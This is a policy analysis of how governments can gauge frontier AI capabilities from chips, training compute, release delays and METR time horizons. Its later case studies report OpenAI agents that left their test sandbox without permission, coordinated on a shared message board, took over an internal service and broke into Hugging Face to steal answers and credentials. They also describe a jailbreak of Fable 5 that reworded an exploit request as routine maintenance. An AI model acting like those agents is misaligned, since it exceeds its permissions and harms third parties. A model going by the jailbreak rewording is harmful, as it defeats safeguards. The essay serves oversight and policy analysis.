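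Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore the later stages of training is therefore outdated. The AI Act's preamble suggests also counting the computing power used for fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data, which now looks like the better rule.

A state can't simply switch from counting chips to tracking loss, because for a closed model it would usually have to get the figure from the developer, who could manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never writes the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give some of the correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this manipulation but might miss subtler kinds.

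### A fixed threshold loses its meaning

Compute is now a weaker indicator of capability, mainly because of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, much as CAISI does. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today, with the same assumptions about chips as before.

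| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s, over 90 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 38 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 6.4 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.1 MW |

After two years, the same capability takes a thirty-sixth of the compute, which is below even the European threshold. By then, a developer who stays just under 10^26 operations can build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier. Cutting the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed, would offset only about 15 months of progress at this rate.

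There are good reasons to doubt that 890 chips would be enough. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much only in large training runs, and help little or even do harm in small ones. In a hypothetical example, a method saves about 10% of the computation at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A group with a small cluster might therefore get much less than a frontier developer's sixfold gain.

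In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested small training runs directly, using up to 10^19 operations. They trained models on different combinations of published model-building recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than a doubling each year, which is well below sixfold. But Patel and Han used only public methods, tested only pretraining and scored the models on fairly easy questions, so some of the difference may come from methods that companies keep secret and from reinforcement learning.

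Secret methods can spread without any transfer of chips. Larsen and colleagues warn that discoveries a company has made but not yet used could leak or be stolen, letting a rival catch up quickly. Satellites could not detect the transfer of a list of data sources or a few pages of code. A state that counts chips therefore has to guess how good the suspect's methods are, and with methods improving sixfold a year, an error of one year changes its estimate by a factor of six.

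### Why computing power still matters

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although single training runs have become a poor measure of it. Developers use most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and they need chips to find out which ideas work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

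progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a company whose AI multiplies its research labour by ten makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if its research compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if its compute also grows tenfold. A company with much faster researchers therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic did this, and that accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, compared with METR's guess of 80%.

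If this is right, a company can't keep accelerating for long without a growing supply of chips, which a state can observe. But that growth would not stand out, because the leading developers have been expanding as fast as they can anyway.

Compute also limits how many copies of a model a company can run. Whether an emergency occurs may depend more on the number of copies than on training, because a million copies of an AI researcher could transform a field, while a single copy would have little effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A group that trained the same model on 890 chips could run about one copy for every 1,900 that OpenAI could. The group could not match OpenAI's pace of research, but it could still do serious harm with a model that is good at hacking or weapons design, where a few copies may be enough.

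A country's total computing capacity is still some evidence of what it can do with AI. A state with very few advanced chips can't run a huge AI workforce, however skilled its engineers are, unless it rents machines abroad.

In countries with plenty of chips, many organizations besides the best-known laboratories could be potential frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was 10% to 15%. If the world total was about 16 million H100-equivalents, that leaves at least 8 million for other uses, from recommendation systems to smaller companies' chatbots. Those chips could support 250 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Few of their owners have the skill to train a frontier model, but a chip count can't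 show which ones do.

The list may soon get shorter. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's threefold. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic have a fifth of the total and keep growing that much faster than everyone else, they will have about 80% of it within five years.

A sudden build-up of computing power is still a useful warning, especially from an organisation that had few chips before. It is less useful when a company rents existing data centres. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, reportedly for up to $15 billion a year including part of a second site. The buildings already existed, so satellite images showed nothing new, and outsiders knew because the deal became public.

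### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. Because the student learns from finished answers, its developer can skip much of the costly work of discovering how to produce them. US agencies and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of doing this.

By a rough calculation, training a student model on another model's outputs takes little hardware. Anthropic's allegation in February 2026 involved 16 million exchanges. If each contained 2,000 tokens and the student was an existing model with 100 billion parameters, one pass through all the exchanges, at six operations per parameter per token, would need about 2 × 10^22 operations. That is about one five-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. Sixty-four H100s could do it in nine days, using less power than a small office building.

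Distillation requires a student model that is already capable, though its developer can download one. The student tends to learn best the skills covered in the exchanges it trains on, and may handle unfamiliar problems much worse than its teacher. Because distillation needs a teacher to copy, it can spread a dangerous capability but is less likely to produce the first model that has it. The evidence of distillation is mostly in the teacher's logs, so a state that wants to detect it has to rely on the teacher's developer, or on spies and tests of the finished student.

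Companies can also distil their own models. Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's cheaper models may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the cheaper model's training total could look small because much of the computation behind it went into training Mythos 5. A state that counted each training run separately would underestimate the computing power behind such a model.

### What a chip count can still rule out

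The number of chips that one of the largest developers owns or rents can't show whether it has trained a dangerous model. With a million H100-equivalents, for example, Anthropic could do 10^26 operations in about three days. The estimate for Horinger shows that far fewer copies of a frontier model are running there than Colossus 2 could run, but it doesn't rule out that someone there has trained one.

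The method is more decisive for small organisations. Suppose a state has good evidence that a group controls no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, including rented ones. At 40% utilisation, the group would need about eight years to do 10^26 operations. A cautious analyst would allow for the group's methods being a year ahead of everyone else's, which cuts the time to about 16 months. With the same allowance, a group with 100 chips would need 13 years, so the analyst could dismiss a claim that it had trained a frontier model from scratch. The group might still have distilled a weaker imitation of a frontier model or stolen the weights of one, and 100 chips would be plenty to run it.

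## How far are unreleased models ahead of released ones?

A chip count can't show how capable a large developer's models are, and outside testers can use only the models it has released. A tester with an ordinary account can learn nearly everything important about the developer's capabilities if its best internal model is three weeks ahead of its best public one, but if the lead is a year, the tester is studying a model that the developer's own researchers stopped using long ago.

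A developer's staff usually get access to a new AI capability first, then its customers, and finally anyone who can download an open-weight model with a similar capability.

### From training run to download

Staff may get a new model almost immediately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives unusually exact dates. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried it might damage the company's own systems. So for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models throughout training, so employees can start using a model before its training ends.

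In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company will experiment with a longer wait, of 14 days, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Customers can wait much longer. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after staff got the model, but gave access only to partners who maintain important software and only for cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so a general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, so another company with the same model might have sold it to everyone.

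The restriction limited what outsiders could learn. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits than Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic's ordinary product line. Someone who tested only Opus 4.8 would have badly underestimated the model Anthropic's staff had been using since February.

Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause may well protect the public, but while it lasts, Anthropic's best internal model can pull further ahead of any model outsiders can test.

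The gap varies widely in other cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. That November, DeepSeek published the weights of a specialised model, DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached the same standard on the same problems, though solutions to them had been online since the summer. A rival can therefore release a capability while the company that first developed it is still withholding it.

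The time open-weight models take to match closed ones depends on when one measures it. On Epoch AI's capability index, Qwen3-235B Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.3 when it came out on 25 July 2025. OpenAI's closed o3 had passed that score 100 days earlier, so the delay appeared to be just over three months. But no other open-weight model in the index beat Qwen's score that year, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. By the end of December, closed models had been ahead of the best open-weight score for more than eight months.

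The delay is shortest on the day of a strong open release, then grows by a day every day until the next one. The scores also have margins of error of several points, so Qwen may have equalled o3. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is near the top of the range these figures suggest.

### What METR measured

To estimate how far ahead unreleased models are after a release delay of a few months, a state needs to know how fast models are improving. METR's time horizons are one of the few measures that express this in units an official can picture.

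METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. CAISI's ability scale uses the same kind of curve, but without human working times.

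A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

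By spring 2026 the tests had too few long tasks to measure the models reliably. METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best public model in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

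The new set also includes a few tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on these. One task was to design tests of AI for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that is good only at checkable work would still need people to decide which research is worth doing.

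METR's measurements add another delay, because each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR published a result for o3 on the day OpenAI released the model, which it could hardly have done without early access. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, but METR had no result until 3 February, eleven weeks later. For Mythos Preview, more than ten weeks passed between the first internal use and METR's published measurement.

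### What a lead of a few months is worth

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is *m* months ahead has a longer horizon by a factor of

2^(m/3.6)

The table applies this to the best public result of 27 hours.

| Lead of the internal model | Factor | Implied time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks | 1.1 | 31 hours |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
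| 8 months | 4.7 | 126 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 272 hours |

When the best public model can complete tasks of three to four days, a company with a three-month lead would have an internal model that could complete tasks of a little over a working week. With an eight-month lead, the internal model could complete about three weeks of work.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the factors in the table are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, an eight-month lead would mean a time horizon 4.1 to 5.5 times as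 long. This difference in reliability matters more for the new tasks, because METR mostly had to estimate how long people would take on them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

Doubling the horizon also doesn't always take the same amount of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, as the formula assumes. But the older data include so few long tasks that nobody can be sure the pattern holds at 100 hours.

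The most serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, so it isn't directly comparable, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the different success rates. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

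Naam adds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, an eight-month lead may give far less than a 4.7-fold advantage in ordinary research. It could still give that much in hacking, where success is easy to check because an attack either gets in or fails. A state that worries mainly about cyberattacks should therefore take METR's trend more seriously than one that worries about AI replacing scientists.

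### Predicting unreleased models from released ones

Officials who know how far internal models usually lead public ones can estimate how capable companies' internal models are by extending the public trend by that lead. If the usual lead were three months and public models were at 27 hours, they would estimate that the best internal models were at about 48 hours.

Competition gives states some reason to trust that unreleased models aren't far ahead of released ones. An unreleased model brings in no sales, and a rival may soon release something better. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models on the chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic shared dates with public ones. The unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. But dprkay took each pair to be versions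 of the same underlying model, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead a new generation might be.

The public data also gave a fairly accurate estimate of how much Anthropic's pace had increased. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9, though only the internal models ruled out the possibility that the speed-up was a single jump at Mythos.

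The method fails if the pace of progress changes or a company starts holding models back for longer. Epoch AI found that progress on its index became almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed.

A single model can also exceed the trend. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's gains were "above the previous trend". It attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. An analyst extrapolating from Anthropic's public models in late February would have predicted a weaker model than the one Anthropic's staff had just received.

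Professional forecasters of AI progress have made similar mistakes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, described the AI-driven speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as "very unexpected". They work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI could replace all of a company's human researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's report, all of them thought it would probably happen during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Although they had followed the public evidence closely, evidence from inside one company moved their forecasts by a year or more.

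The forecast would be least reliable in the emergency that a state most needs to notice. Suppose a company's AI speeds up its research so much that its models' time horizon doubles every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6. A three-month lead would then multiply the time horizon by 3.2 instead of 1.8, and an eight-month lead would multiply it by 22 instead of 4.7. The company would also have strong reasons not to release its models, because they would be dangerous to sell and most valuable for building the next one, so its lead would probably grow longer too.

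Officials who assumed a three-month lead at the old pace would expect an internal model with a 48-hour horizon. If the company had instead spent eight months at the new pace, starting from 27 hours, the horizon would be nearly 600 hours, about twelve times their estimate. No test yet measures horizons that long, so the 600-hour figure means little, but the officials' estimate would still be far too low.

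The public trend might look normal throughout, because other companies would keep releasing models. A long gap between releases from a company that usually releases something every few months would be a clue, though a failed training run or a shortage of chips could also cause one. Anthropic announced its pause, but a company might not announce one if it had something to hide.

A restricted release gives states more people to ask about a model than no release would. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software organisations and to outside testers, including government bodies. A state that wasn't among the testers could ask one of the organisations with access, although a contract might stop that organisation from answering. When nobody outside the developer has used a model, officials can extend the trend in released models to estimate a reasonable minimum for what the leading companies have,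 but not a maximum.

### What anyone can already download

Open-weight models tend to show a capability only after the leading companies already have it, but they are firm evidence of what many others can do. Once a model's weights are public, criminals, small states and hobbyists can all use it, so officials don't have to guess who has access. The developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. An ally or a court that doubts a test result can download the same file and repeat the test.

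An open-weight model's first test scores will often be too low, because people keep improving the model after its release by retraining it, giving it better tools and removing its refusals. A state should therefore retest important models months later, with the best modifications it can find.

Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long a capability takes to get from a developer's staff to anyone with suitable hardware. Anthropic's staff had an early version in February 2026. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI rated about as good as the later Mythos 5 at attacking networks. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which seems likely, the process took about nine months.

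A government that learned of the ability in February could have used those nine months to repair its networks and warn hospitals, banks and utilities. One that first learned of it by testing the downloadable model would have had no time to do this, and restricting a single company would no longer have contained the danger.

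## Can outside signs be read correctly and in time?

An early warning gives a government more time only if officials understand what it means. In the summer of 2026, the US government twice received evidence about frontier models from companies other than their developers. In June, Amazon reported that it had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's new Fable 5. About a day later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. In July, Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into its servers. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was, and OpenAI, which had built it, didn't know at first either.

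### What Amazon found

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The government therefore needed to know whether Fable 5's safeguards kept that capability from the public, and didn't need Amazon to tell it that the capability existed.

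Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, describes the researchers' test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They gave Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models both software with known flaws and new software in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers reworded the request as routine maintenance. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

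At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either version. Lutnick gave no reason but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it turned both versions off for everyone that evening.

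Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

### A dispute about significance

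David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, posted the government's side on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

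Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and it called the flaws the report described minor and already known. Over the next two weeks, it gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

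There is a reasonable case for the government's alarm. If Amazon's researchers got past one filter within three days, hostile researchers with months to work might get past the rest, and the government might first learn of it from an attack. The security expert Bruce Schneier also wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction within days (*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). But Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, so a request that got past them could still be far from dangerous. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

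The decision should have depended on whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from another model. According to Anthropic's figures, it didn't. Anthropic is an interested party, but the few outsiders known to have read the report agreed. Moussouris called the order "misguided". TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, also reviewed the research and sided with Anthropic.

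*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter against the controls, signed by about 100 security professionals. The signatories argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, which weakens the letter as evidence. The signatories could speak from their daily work about what rival models do, but most couldn't judge what Amazon had found.

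The government could have run Anthropic's comparison itself. Fable 5 and its rivals were all on sale, and repeating a few requests on several models takes only hours. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and requested the results (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked who had carried out the technical evaluations behind the order.

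### Claims from unnamed sources

The letters, the dates and both sides' public statements are on the record. Much of the rest comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. The main accounts are *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

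| Claim | Source | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with officials on 11 June, during a call about something else | Two people familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan | Another source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback |
| At least five other companies also called officials | People who spoke to Axios | Axios didn't name the companies |
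| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models | A source at Anthropic | An official said that talks had already gone on for hours |
| The NSA wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out | *Washington Post* report, relayed by Herrera and Nolan | The NSA has not published its reasons |
| A China-linked group had got access to Mythos | One person, in Albergotti | Anthropic says officials never raised this with it |

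If the report about the NSA is right, Amazon's call prompted a decision that part of the government already favoured. The *Post* linked the agency's distrust to Anthropic's list of Mythos users. The government had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer promptly cut off a telecoms company when asked. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that in late June the NSA and the Pentagon had still not approved Fable 5's return, although other agencies were satisfied.

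Test results can be overstated when they are repeated, as a public claim about the NSA's tests shows. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, and attributed this to the NSA's director. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* carried a narrower account, which an anonymous official later gave the Associated Press. The official said the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours in a joint test with intelligence agencies, which doesn't mean that it could exploit them in that time. Both accounts are worrying, but only Warner's describes a model that can already break into the country's best-protected networks.

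### The settlement

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick lifted the controls in return for three commitments. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

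Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but stops harmless programming requests more often. It promised government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with Anthropic staff and computing power to help them. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not share the alarm, but Anthropic is the only public source for this account.

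Neither side had to admit a mistake. Lutnick's notice referred to the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which leaves open whether the risks in June had justified the order. Anthropic's new filter doesn't show that the government was right either, because the company may have had a commercial reason to add it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and that a hostile government able to switch off its products could have obstructed the listing. Although a warning from outside the developer started the dispute, the government ended up relying more on the developer's cooperation.

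### An intruder nobody recognised

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July, looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking with their usual safeguards off. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intruder, and how the company then used AI to reconstruct the break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement when it published the disclosure on 16 July.

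OpenAI later reconstructed what its own staff had seen, and when.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | A team sees an agent using a shared message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | An alert goes off; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | |
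| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out to the internet again | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is safe | |
| 19 July | A new alert; staff see no link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Staff find stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | Hugging Face confirms the match |
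| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | The public learns whose agents they were |

Hugging Face could tell from its records that the intruder was an AI agent, but not which model was behind it. It considered a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some of the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An investigator who started from those guesses would have looked for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

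Hugging Face did have a strong clue. During its investigation, the company found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, along with an account on another company's service that the agents had used for storage. It isn't public when its staff noticed either one or how they interpreted them. A server name alone would be poor proof, since a competent attacker can plant one or route an attack through someone else's machines. The evidence became convincing when OpenAI found the same account and stolen credentials in its own records.

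The companies' early accounts differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later account includes all of these, so each company had probably described the part it could see best. Anyone who had only one company's records in July would have understood only part of what the agents could do.

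### How good the evidence was

The evidence from July showed a capability very directly. Agents had broken into a real company without a person directing them, so nobody could object that the test was artificial. Amazon's report was direct evidence of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but it didn't show that the gap gave access to Mythos-level hacking, as officials feared.

Attribution was trivial in June because Amazon had tested a named product. In July it took five days from Hugging Face's disclosure, and the answer came from the developer, OpenAI. OpenAI had little reason to accuse itself falsely, so its admission is believable. If it had kept quiet, a court order based on the server name might have led investigators to the same records, but probably not within five days.

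Officials in June acted about a day after Amazon's call, which is fast for any government, but partly because they didn't wait for a proper comparison with other models. In July, the break-in was over three days before the public heard of it. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had told the FBI, but it was still unclear when (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The FBI declined to comment.

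The order against Fable 5 also made the evidence harder to check. While the model was on sale, anyone with an account could have tried to repeat Amazon's test. After Anthropic switched it off, outsiders had to rely on a private report, the developer's figures and officials who wouldn't explain themselves. The July evidence was more convincing because two companies with different reasons to be careful found the same credentials in their separate records. OpenAI also had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, review the agents' behaviour, and both were to publish their findings independently.

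### False alarms and missed alarms

Real emergencies are presumably rare, so even careful officials will raise many false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year about dangerous models, and ten of them describe real emergencies. In a quick review, officials recognise nine of the ten but also raise false alarms over 5% of the other 990 reports, or about 50. Only nine of the agency's 59 or so alarms, about 15%, are real.

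Now suppose a second team repeats the key experiment before anyone acts, confirming 90% of the real alarms and ruling out 90% of the false ones. About eight real alarms and five false ones remain, so 62% of the alarms are now real. The check takes time and misses roughly one more emergency. These numbers are invented, but checking does help as long as the second team doesn't repeat the first team's mistakes. For the same reason, the calls from at least five other companies in June would have added little if the callers had all heard about the same Amazon report.

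A 15% chance may still be enough to justify action. If *L* is the loss from ignoring a real emergency and *C* is the cost of stopping a harmless model, officials should act when the chance that the emergency is real exceeds

C / (C + L)

If ignoring an emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless shutdown, a 5% chance of an emergency is enough to justify a shutdown, but if it is only three times as bad, the chance must be 25%. Officials can therefore disagree about what to do even when they agree entirely about the evidence. The formula also shows that weaker evidence can justify milder measures, such as a 72-hour block on one kind of request, which is far less disruptive than withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people.

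Judged on Amazon's report alone, the June order looks like a false alarm. The government may have had better evidence that it never published, perhaps from the NSA's tests or about Chinese access, so outsiders can't be sure. British hospitals had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns, and the order left defenders everywhere without one of their best tools for over two weeks. A false alarm could also make officials wary of acting on the next report.

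OpenAI's staff understandably missed alarms because the obvious explanation for a hacking alert during a hacking test is that the test is working. That explanation was partly right on 27 June, when they traced the activity to a test and let it run. On 5 July they recognised a serious compromise, took the service offline and made repairs, but the company's incident-response leaders didn't realise that agents were communicating with each other and building on each other's work. An outside inspector who saw the same alerts might have made the same mistake.

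### What the reporters had to gain

Amazon had reasons both to keep quiet about Fable 5 and to speak. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents out Claude models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money if the government restricted them. That makes its warning more believable. But Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon told Anthropic first, and that Jassy stressed that his worry extended to every company's frontier models. Neither detail suggests an attempt to sabotage one rival. The motives of the other companies that reportedly called officials are harder to judge because those companies are unnamed.

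Hugging Face had interests too. Its business depends on people sharing open models, and its disclosure stressed that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 had done the analysis on Hugging Face's own machines. This may well be true, but it also promotes open models. After the incident, OpenAI let Hugging Face use its models without the strictest filters. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Investigators should note both facts, although OpenAI's records support his view.

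Even the choice of an expert can become part of the dispute. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that the White House regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether a weaker model can find the same flaws, but an expert picked by one side during a dispute will rarely persuade the other. A government could avoid this by agreeing with developers on a panel of reviewers beforehand and having the reviewers repeat the experiment rather than give an opinion.

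Harsh reactions may also discourage people from reporting. Ben Murphy of IFP warned that the June order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A cloud company might also hesitate to call about a weakness if the call could lead to its own customers losing a product the next day.

### Reporting duties and shared records

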